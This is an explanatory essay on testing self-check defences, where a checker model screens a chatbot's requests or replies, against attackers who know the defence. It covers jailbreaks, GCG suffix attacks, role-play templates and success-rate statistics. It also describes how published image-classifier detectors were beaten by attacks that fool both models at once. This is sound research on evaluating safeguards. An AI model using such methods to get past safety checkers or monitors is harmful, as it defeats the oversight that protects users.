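# Testing self-check defences for language models against attackers who know the defence

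## What a self-check defence is, and what it means to attack one knowingly

A self-check defence is a safeguard for chatbots and other products built on large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A language model called the checker judges or revises a request or a reply before the user sees a reply. The model that writes the reply is called the generator. The checker is often the same model as the generator, and may run as a second call to it. The generator, checker and refusal rule together make up the defended pipeline, which is the system the user interacts with.

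Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers have two main ways around that training. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the text makes the model act against the user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern harmful content in general, while injections target particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files. These terms are not used consistently. The OECD, summarising a taxonomy by the US standards institute NIST, lists both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection, and only the indirect kind involves planted text. The early self-check defences dealt with jailbreaks.

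### Why a second look might help

A model may be able to catch harmful text it has just written, because checking a text is a different task from writing one. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier argument that training gives a model two competing aims, to produce probable text and to avoid harmful text. Once a reply has opened by agreeing to help, the probable continuation is more help. The checker avoids this pressure because it starts from a finished text and a new question. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) concludes from its own tests that strings that stopped a model from refusing a request left its ability to classify that request intact.

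Research on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each token, gives this some support. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. At each position, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which gives a direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

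Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, so the right answer for a harmless request was "no". Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "no", although the same push made the model refuse an ordinary harmless request. Refusing and judging harm therefore seem to be partly separate processes in these models, and a jailbreak can disable one without the other, as some of the jailbreaks they examined did.

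The exception was persuasive attacks, which reworded the request to include reasons for answering it. Under these attacks, the harmfulness signal sometimes moved to the harmless side as well. A classifier based on that signal caught every jailbreak built from a ready-made template on two of the three models, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasive ones. A model that checks the same persuasive request a second time may therefore repeat its first mistake.

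Measuring the reply solves part of this problem. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the same kind of measurement over the first 32 tokens of the reply. When one attack rewrote the request, the request did not register as harmful, but the reply's activations resembled those of other harmful replies. An attack that disguised the request as computer code left a weaker signal in both the request and the reply.

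Neither result shows that a checker will work. A model can have an internal signal of harmfulness and still give the wrong answer when asked whether content is harmful. Also, the jailbreaks in both analyses targeted the generator's refusal and were not designed to change the harmfulness signal.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and wraps the request in a jailbreak. The generator receives the whole message and writes the email if the jailbreak works. An undefended chatbot would then show the email to the user. Phute and colleagues' system instead inserts it into a fixed template with a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains harmful content, and sends this to the checker. The checker sees the email and the question but none of the user's message. If it answers yes, the system withholds the email. Phute and colleagues report that this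 cut attack success to virtually zero on a small fixed test.

Brown and colleagues give the general rule in words, and it is easily put in symbols. Let x be the request, y = G(x) the generator's reply, and r a fixed refusal. The checker E reads some text z and outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The pipeline P then returns

P(x) = y if E(z) = 0

P(x) = r if E(z) = 1

To succeed, an attacker needs a single input for which both y is harmful and E(z) is 0.

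A language model can answer a yes/no question without saying yes or no. Llama 2 occasionally did this in tests by Phute and colleagues, who sorted its answers by hand. A deployed pipeline has to handle such answers automatically. Treating them as harmful will block more innocent users, but treating them as harmless lets an attacker get through just by confusing the checker.

What z contains is the main design choice, and Brown and colleagues test three versions of it.

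The checker can read the request alone (z = x). This placement takes the least compute, because the generator never runs on a flagged request and the request is usually short. It is also the most exposed to attack, because the attacker writes everything the checker reads except the template. The same string goes to both models, so the attacker can include material aimed at each. The placement also depends on the harm being visible in the request, a dependence that persuasion attacks exploited.

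The checker can read only the reply (z = y). The system then spends compute on replies it will discard, but the user never writes to the checker directly. Brown and colleagues say this "may" make the checker harder to attack, and they are right to hedge. Generators follow instructions, so a user has considerable influence over what a reply contains. An attacker can still use the reply to influence the checker, though this channel is narrower and less reliable than direct input.

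The checker can also read both texts (z = x and y together). This gives it the most context, which some replies need. A list of quantities and temperatures, for example, may look like a recipe until the checker sees the question. Reading both takes the most compute, since the checker must process every token of both texts, and it again lets the attacker write text that the checker reads directly.

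Another variant revises a bad reply instead of blocking it. According to Phute and colleagues, one iterative scheme of this kind increases generation time by 300%.

### What the tests count

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains harmful output from the system under test. Everything hangs on the last four words. Take 100 harmful requests, each carrying a jailbreak. Suppose the generator complies with 80 of them and the checker flags 72 of those 80 cases. The generator's ASR is 80%. The pipeline's is 8%, because eight harmful replies reach the user. The checker's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful cases it flags, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. In general

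ASR of the pipeline = ASR of the generator × (1 − TPR)

Brown and colleagues report the combined figure for this reason, and measure the checker's contribution by comparing that figure with the generator's own attack success rate (ASR).

The formula holds only if the TPR is measured on the cases in which this attack succeeded against the generator. A checker that catches 98% of some other collection of harmful texts may catch a smaller share of the attacker's inputs, because an attacker who knows about the checker will look for inputs on which it errs more often.

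The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests or replies that the checker blocks. An ASR means little without it, because a useless system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Even a small FPR matters because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a checker with an FPR of 1% will block about 10,000 harmless requests in every million, which contain only 1,000 harmful ones.

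### Attackers who know, and attackers who do not

All of these rates depend on the attacker. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and NIST (2025) organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by much the same properties. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written for an earlier generation of defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because some sufficiently powerful attacker can always win. They also argue that an attack outside the stated threat model may be informative but does not count as breaking the defence.

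Access comes in grades. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three:

- A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output.
- A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.
- A black-box attacker without scores sees the final text and nothing else.

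*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" setting as the lowest level of attacker knowledge and access. The attacker knows nothing about the system and has no direct access to it, so they must prepare the attack elsewhere without knowing whether it will work.

An attacker's position on this scale may differ between the two models in a pipeline. The generator could be an open model while the checker sits behind a company's interface. Knowledge and access can also differ. Someone who has read the paper knows the checking prompt word for word, but may only be able to use the pipeline through a chat window. Brown and colleagues give their attacker unlimited queries to the pipeline but no access to the weights, and they assume that such an attacker can always infer the checker's verdict from the response. Under that assumption,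 each query yields one bit of information about the checker.

A static attack set is a fixed list of attack inputs or harmful replies, collected without reference to the defence under test. It is quick to run and can be used to compare defences. An adaptive attack is built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Static sets measure a defence's average performance against existing attacks, while adaptive attacks are meant to find its worst-case performance. A good average is weak evidence of a good worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker does not sample at random and could search for it deliberately.

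The standard automated attack of the period, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), falls between the two. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG uses the gradients of open models to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. These strings also worked on closed commercial models, whose gradients the attacker could not see, though their success varied widely from model to model.

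A fresh GCG run against a defended generator searches for new attacks instead of replaying old ones. But in its original form, GCG optimises only for the generator's compliance and ignores any checker, so surviving it shows only that the pipeline can withstand an attacker who doesn't know about the checker.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the published checking prompt

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for a military cipher. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, by Gantmann and Akhawe, reprints them in English. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*,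 gives the modern reading that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else counts as public.

Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget the third requirement, that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs allowed secrets but wanted them to be few and easy to replace.

Carlini and colleagues apply both ideas to machine learning. The attacker should know everything about the defence except a small secret, which must meet two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must be unable to learn anything about the secret. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what an output would have been without the vector can subtract that from the actual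 output to recover it.

Phute and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both printed their checking prompts, as good scientific practice demands, so an attacker facing those exact defences has the prompt. A real service could write its own prompt and keep it private, so that outsiders would have to attack without it. That is a legitimate threat model, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence meant for a real adversary without access to the model needs a different evaluation from one that claims worst-case robustness. But a defence that relies on a secret has to show that the secret is hard to extract and can be replaced if it leaks, and a checking prompt looks weak on both conditions. Each verdict that a user can infer reveals a little about how the checker decides. Replacement is the harder problem. A prompt is easy to reword, but unlike a new cryptographic key, which is drawn at random,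 the new wording can inherit the weaknesses of the old. It goes to the same model, which learned what "harmful" means from the same training, so an input that fooled the checker under the old wording may well fool it under the new one.

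## The fixed tests behind the first reported gains

Phute and colleagues published their checking prompt, but their experiments didn't include attacks that used it against the checker. The paper was very short, accepted for the Tiny Papers track of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, and its tests were small. Even so, researchers proposing later defences used its yes-or-no question as the baseline to beat, and Phute and colleagues report on their code page that ADP, a large payroll company, has deployed the method.

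### A hundred replies per model

The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To get the harmful replies, they modified prompts from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published alongside GCG. The printed examples suggest that role-play worked on GPT-3.5. In one, the model offers phishing advice for the user's "spy character". With Llama 2, the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer, had the model continue it, and picked out the harmful continuations by hand.

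Each reply then went into a template with the yes-or-no question either before or after it. With the question first, Llama 2 judged 77% of its own replies correctly and flagged 42% of the harmless ones. With the question last, accuracy rose to 94.6% and the share of harmless replies it flagged fell to 9%. One plausible reason is that a language model predicts what comes next, and an answer is the obvious continuation when the text ends with a question.

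When the harmful and harmless halves are the same size, accuracy is just an average:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Solving for the true positive rate gives about 96% with the question first and 98% with the question last. Moving the question therefore barely changed how much harm the checker caught, and nearly all the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless replies. The headline claim that the defence cuts attack success to "virtually 0" depends only on the true positive rate, so it would look almost as good for the question-first version, which blocks two in five harmless replies.

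(The figures don't quite fit 50 replies a side, since 9% of 50 is four and a half replies. Perhaps some of Llama 2's unclear answers dropped out of the count. On a sample this small, that can move a rate by a couple of points.)

The harmful replies were probably easy to recognise. Every Llama 2 example that Phute and colleagues print begins by agreeing to help and restating the harmful request in plain words, because the researchers had supplied that opening. A checker could classify these replies correctly from the first line. The text after that opening is sometimes barely harmful. One supposed fake news story drifts into a remark about the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1980s. An attacker who knew about the checker would have good reason to avoid replies that are so easy to identify as harmful.

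Phute and colleagues tried to run GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, but could not reproduce it. They cite a public bug report about the attack's code, whose title describes the optimisation as unstable. Their study therefore contains no optimised attack, even against the generator alone. Brown and colleagues, whose own self-check held up well against ready-made GCG strings, also criticise the earlier paper for how little it tested attacked inputs.

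### One factor out of two

The pipeline's attack success rate has two factors, the generator's own attack success rate (h) and the checker's miss rate (m = 1 − TPR), and both depend on the attack. Phute and colleagues estimated m, but they could not estimate h because they picked harmful replies by hand, which sets h to 1.

That gap matters less than it sounds, because h can't be larger than 1, so the pipeline's attack success rate can't be larger than m. If the checker misses almost nothing, the success rate stays low however often the generator produces harmful replies. The difficulty is knowing how precisely 50 replies can measure m and whether m stays the same when the attack changes.

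A true positive rate of 98% on 50 harmful replies corresponds to one miss, or an estimated m of 2%. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05% to 10.6%. If the true miss rate were at the upper end, a sample of 50 would contain one miss or none only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, the sample would contain one or more misses only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a checker that misses one harmful reply in 2,000 or one that misses more than one in ten.

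Even a perfect score on a small test leaves the true miss rate uncertain. With no misses in 50 harmful replies, the confidence interval still reaches 7.1%, and it would take about 370 harmful replies with no misses to bring the upper end below 1%. The same caution applies to any reported zero. Panda et al. (2024), in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, report that having Llama 2 improve its own replies cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 46% to 0%, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks they tested.

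A larger sample would narrow the interval, but only for replies drawn in the same way. The calculation treats the 50 replies as a random draw from everything the attack produces. Hand-picked replies are not quite a random draw even for the original attack, and they provide very little evidence about m for an attack that produces a different kind of text.

### The same question against other attacks

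*SafeDecoding* (2024), a paper proposing a different defence, reports both factors in a comparison. It applied Phute and colleagues' method to Llama 2 and to Vicuna, an open chatbot with weaker safety training, and ran six attacks on each, none of them adapted to the checker. Three attacks searched for prompts that worked on the particular model: GCG, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm) and PAIR (which repeatedly edits the request). The other three used ready-made prompts: DeepInception, a fixed role-play template; SAP30, an existing set of attack prompts; and 77 jailbreak templates collected online.

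Dividing the attack success rate with the checker by the rate without it gives the implied miss rate.

| Attack | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with self-check | Implied miss rate | Llama 2 alone | Llama 2 with self-check | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 12% | 12% | 32% | 12% | 38% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 88% | 88% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
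| SAP30 | 83% | 16% | 19% | 0% | 0% | none to compute |
| Online templates | 40% | 12% | 30% | 0% | 0% | none to compute |

Some of these rates rest on very few cases. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used 50 harmful requests, so Llama 2's 2% under AutoDAN is a single reply. The scoring is also crude. It counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even a harmless ramble that the checker had rightly let through. This probably inflates the 88% for DeepInception, but the defence still did poorly against that attack. When GPT-4 rated the harm in Vicuna's replies from 1 to 5, the checker lowered the average only from 3.62 to 3.00 for DeepInception, compared with 4.7 to 1.40 for GCG.

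GCG and DeepInception both succeed every time against Vicuna alone, but with the checker added, one succeeds seven times as often as the other. A researcher who ranks attacks by how well they beat a generator's refusals could not predict this difference, and most collections of jailbreaks were built using that ranking or something close to it.

The same ranking can also discard the attacks that most often beat the pipeline. Suppose one attack gets a harmful reply from the generator 80% of the time and the checker misses 2% of those replies, so the attack beats the pipeline 1.6% of the time. A second attack gets a harmful reply only 40% of the time, but in a form that the checker misses half the time, so it beats the pipeline 20% of the time. Anyone collecting strong jailbreaks would have kept the first attack and dropped the second.

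The Llama 2 results are also relevant to where the question is placed. *SafeDecoding* put the question before the text and only the answering instructions after it. With the checker on, Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 6.38 to 1.31, which the paper attributes to the checker flagging harmless replies. This is consistent with the 42% false positive rate that Phute and colleagues found when the question came first.

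A larger re-test also found weaker results for the question-last version. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, compared a yes-or-no self-check with their own defence. GCG produced only 60 jailbreaks from 520 requests to Llama 2, so they also wrote the start of a compliant reply into the model's turn, then sorted the output by hand. This gave them 484 harmful replies to test alongside 552 harmless ones. They compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no", rather than reading the checker's one-word answer, so that they could choose how strict the checker should be.

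At the setting that caught 90% of the harmful replies, Llama 2 also flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones. In the original test, it caught about 98% of the harmful replies and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. The small sample probably doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the 95% interval around 9% of 50 ends a little above 20%. The two tests used different replies and may have worded the question differently. Zhang and colleagues also had a reason to want a weak baseline, but they published their data, so anyone can check.

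In their other comparisons, a checker's error rates depended heavily on what it read. One part of AdvBench is mostly requests for harmful instructions, and the other is mostly insults and threats. With detection of harmful text again fixed at 90%, Llama 2 flagged 1.8% of harmless replies when the harmful text was insults and threats it had written itself. It flagged 66.7% when the harmful text was instructions written by another model, Mistral 7B.

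Zhang and colleagues had only written verdicts, without scores, from Claude 2.1, a commercial model. It caught between 48% and 77% of the harmful replies across five combinations of generator and harmful material, so it missed 23% to 52%, again with no one attacking the checker. It caught 69% of the insults and threats it had generated itself.

### Public prompts and new ones

Another weakness of fixed test sets is that developers can see them. A developer who trains a model on published jailbreaks, or adjusts a checking prompt until it does well on them, may overfit and end up with a checker that recognises little beyond those prompts. Even an honest developer will overfit somewhat by trying ten wordings of a question on the same hundred texts and reporting the best one.

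Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared how ten publicly available guardrails performed on old and new prompts. Guardrails are models trained specifically to label content as harmful or harmless. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful aim as business, research or other professional work. Young measured accuracy, the share of prompts that a guardrail labelled correctly.

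Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young's margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, so the 57-point gap is too large to be noise. But the two pools also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which made up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will do well on harmless prompts, so it will score better on the public pool even if it is no worse at spotting new attacks.

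Young's totals are enough to roughly separate the two effects. The last two columns below count only harmful prompts. They show ranges because Young does not report separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
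| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(Young's breakdown by source adds up to 100 more prompts than his stated total. The reconstruction uses his totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which do match his accuracy figures.)

When only harmful prompts are counted, Qwen3Guard's detection rate still drops, from about nine in ten of the public prompts to about one in three of the new ones. The reported 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B nearly disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. The rest of its public score came from letting harmless prompts through.

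The reason Qwen3Guard does so much worse on new prompts is less clear. Young suspects that its training data included public test prompts, but accepts that his results cannot prove it. The new prompts are also subtler. Many of the old ones ask outright for something like malware, while in one of Young's printed examples, a supplier's employee asks how to access a vendor database, which a real supplier might well want to know. Young also wrote his prompts in styles he expected to work. A cleaner test of overfitting would use new prompts written in the same blunt style as the old ones, so that only their age differed.

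Guardrails also differ somewhat from self-checks, because a chat model answering one question about its own reply has had no special training on labelled attacks. It has therefore had less opportunity to overfit, but it has still had some, since AdvBench and many jailbreaks have been on the public web, where developers gather training text, since 2023 or earlier.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that the public detector protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JailbreakBench collection. F1 combines how many harmful items a detector catches with how often its flags are correct. *GuardNet* treats the drop as evidence of memorisation, but it may partly reflect a change of task. Those JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmless, and contain little for a detector built to spot injected instructions to flag.

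Old attacks cause a different problem when the generator already resists them. In the *SafeDecoding* results, SAP30 and the online templates drew no harmful replies from Llama 2 even without a defence. Adding a checker and reporting a 0% attack success rate would be accurate, but it would not measure the checker's performance, because there were no harmful replies to catch. The largest source in Young's public pool consists of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, so a test run in late 2025 relied heavily on attacks written for models two or three years older.

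New kinds of attack also appear before anyone has a test set for them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) evaluates a guardrail in commercial use on six new threats, three of which had no public benchmark until the researchers built one.

### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are still worth running first because they are quick and repeatable. Testing a hundred saved replies takes only a hundred calls to the checker, while an optimised attack needs a new search whenever the defence changes. Phute and colleagues could attribute the fall in false positives to the position of the question because they tested both versions of the prompt on the same texts. The comparison would have been much harder to interpret if an adaptive attack had found different inputs for each version.

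The same property makes fixed sets useful for comparing products and catching regressions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, tests all the guardrails on prompts from the same six datasets, including 600 multi-turn attacks and 315 jailbreaks in Bengali. It counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model behind it, so it measures the product h × m rather than the checker's share alone. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* keeps six public benchmarks to check that each update aimed at new threats has not damaged the guardrail's general performance.

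Fixed test sets work better for harmless requests than for harmful ones. Ordinary users don't search for requests that the checker will wrongly flag, so a fixed sample can give a fair estimate of the false positive rate as long as it resembles real traffic. *SoK* uses 805 everyday instructions for this, plus 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

For harmful requests, a fixed test is most informative when the defence fails. The best attacker can always use the tested attack, so they can do at least as well as it did. DeepInception's 88% success rate is therefore enough to reject Vicuna as its own checker in that set-up, without testing a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues' results also rule out Mistral 7B, which had to flag at least 80% of harmless replies to catch 90% of harmful ones with the yes-or-no question.

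## What tests of image-classifier defences taught

A fixed test can show that a defence is weak, but not that it will hold once attackers start working on it. Researchers trying to protect image classifiers ran into this problem between 2017 and 2020 and worked out many of the testing standards that apply to self-check defences.

An image classifier C assigns a picture x to one of a fixed list of classes. Attackers can often change the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the classifier gives a different answer. The altered picture x', which is close to x but has C(x') ≠ C(x), is called an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong class t that C should report. The distance between x and x', called the distortion, is usually measured as either the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values or the largest change to any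 one pixel. Because pixel values are nearly continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient, repeatedly calculating which small change to each pixel would help most and then making it.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. The result resembles a self-check defence, with one model doing the task and a second judgement deciding whether to accept the input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers, using three kinds of attacker:

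- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and doesn't know that the detector exists.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool both models.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

By this classification, the published tests of the yes-or-no self-check by Phute and colleagues and in *SafeDecoding* used zero-knowledge attackers.

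A detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers. The limited-knowledge test should come last, because it is worth running only if the detector withstands the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge attack. Otherwise, the first two results already determine its outcome.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker with zero knowledge of the defence, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which read the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

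An attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence could beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The detectors were tested on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could beat every detector with changes too small to see.

### One detector in detail

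Gong and colleagues trained a second neural network to tell ordinary pictures from adversarial ones. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for MNIST, it caught 98% of new adversarial examples made without knowledge of it.

Their standard attack, before any adaptation, looks for the picture x' that minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c · ℓ(x')

The first term is the squared distortion. The second is a loss, which falls as the classifier moves towards the target class t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The loss is

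ℓ(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x')ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, before conversion to a probability. The loss falls until the target class's score exceeds the highest other score by κ, then stays flat, so the attack does not distort the image further to make the classifier more confident.

To bring in the detector, Carlini and Wagner built one function out of both models. Let Z_F be the classifier's scores for its N classes, and let Z_D be the detector's score, which is positive when it judges a picture adversarial. The combined function G has N + 1 classes:

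G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ

The extra class stands for "adversarial". Suppose the classifier's top score is 10 (the method requires a positive top score). If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 15 and wins. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class gets 5 and the classifier's own answer wins. So whenever G assigns a picture to the target class, the classifier has given the wrong answer and the detector has accepted the picture.

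Carlini and Wagner then ran their standard attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it, an increase of 13% that they round to "about 10%". The 98% detection rate was accurate only for attackers who weren't trying to fool the detector.

Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a closely related defence, which adds an extra class for adversarial pictures to the classifier itself. They split the training data in half, trained the defender's model on one half and a stand-in on the other, then attacked the stand-in and tried the resulting pictures on the defender's model. The pictures fooled it 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure without the defence. They report identical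 results for Gong's detector. A company that keeps its checker private should therefore ask how easily an outsider could build a similar one.

### A failed attack may be a bad attack

Carlini and Wagner could have used many other formulas for the extra class. They chose one that is mostly linear because c has to balance the loss against the distortion throughout the search. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no single value of c works. The attack barely changes the picture when c is too low and ignores distortion when c is too high. Probabilities vary this much, but raw scores usually stay within one order of magnitude.

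Another of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, on the theory that the answers would vary more for adversarial pictures, and flagged any picture whose answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures. If they had stopped there, they could have published 60% as the detection rate against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

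The combined loss function was at fault. It had no good value of c because the detector measured variation in probabilities. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the sum of the ordinary loss over several fixed random versions of the classifier. A picture that fools every version will also produce little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading this detector required larger changes to the images. Mean distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break.

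A detector can also succeed for a reason unrelated to attacks. One of the ten looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels, and it worked on MNIST. MNIST's digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and the detector was responding to the changes that standard attacks made there. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the statistical difference between clean and attacked images disappeared. The harmful Llama 2 replies that Phute and colleagues printed all opened by agreeing to help, which may have offered a similar shortcut.

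Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to report true and false positive rates separately and, at a minimum, to give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Phute and colleagues' checker flagged 9% of harmless Llama 2 replies, so its detection rate of about 98% is weak evidence of how well it would do at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Defences that broke the attacker's gradient

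Testing improved after 2017, and more researchers ran gradient attacks on their own defences. Some defences then appeared to work because they stopped the gradient from guiding the search, even though adversarial examples were still there to find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its input to a few levels.
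- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defence runs a long chain of computations.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team circumvented six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The other two, whose claims held, used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The better known of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

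One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s. A version that also used adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attack its developers wrote for it. But images made to fool a different model cut that accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the developers' attack was evidently weak. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the classifier's answer and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their attack cut accuracy to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

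By the same logic, it is a warning sign if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit ever fails.

The last of these signs applied to a detector called LID, which measures how far a picture lies from its neighbours inside the network. Its developers had added a term for LID to the attacker's loss and reported that the attack had 0% success, even with no limit on distortion. Athalye and colleagues found that this term misdirected the search. They removed it and altered pictures only to make the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered pictures, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. An attack tailored to a defence can be weaker than one that ignores it, so its failure is not evidence that the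 defence works until someone has checked the attacker's search.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that targets the finished defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the held-out test data in ordinary machine learning. Adjusting a defence until it survives one particular attack is a form of overfitting.

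### Counting the worst case for each example

A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Suppose three attacks on five pictures give these invented results:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
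| 5 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

An attacker who wants picture 4 misclassified can try all three attacks and needs only one to work. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each picture and then averaging across pictures, which gives a success rate of 80%. Averaging the success rates of the three attacks gives 33%, and reporting only the strongest attack gives 40%.

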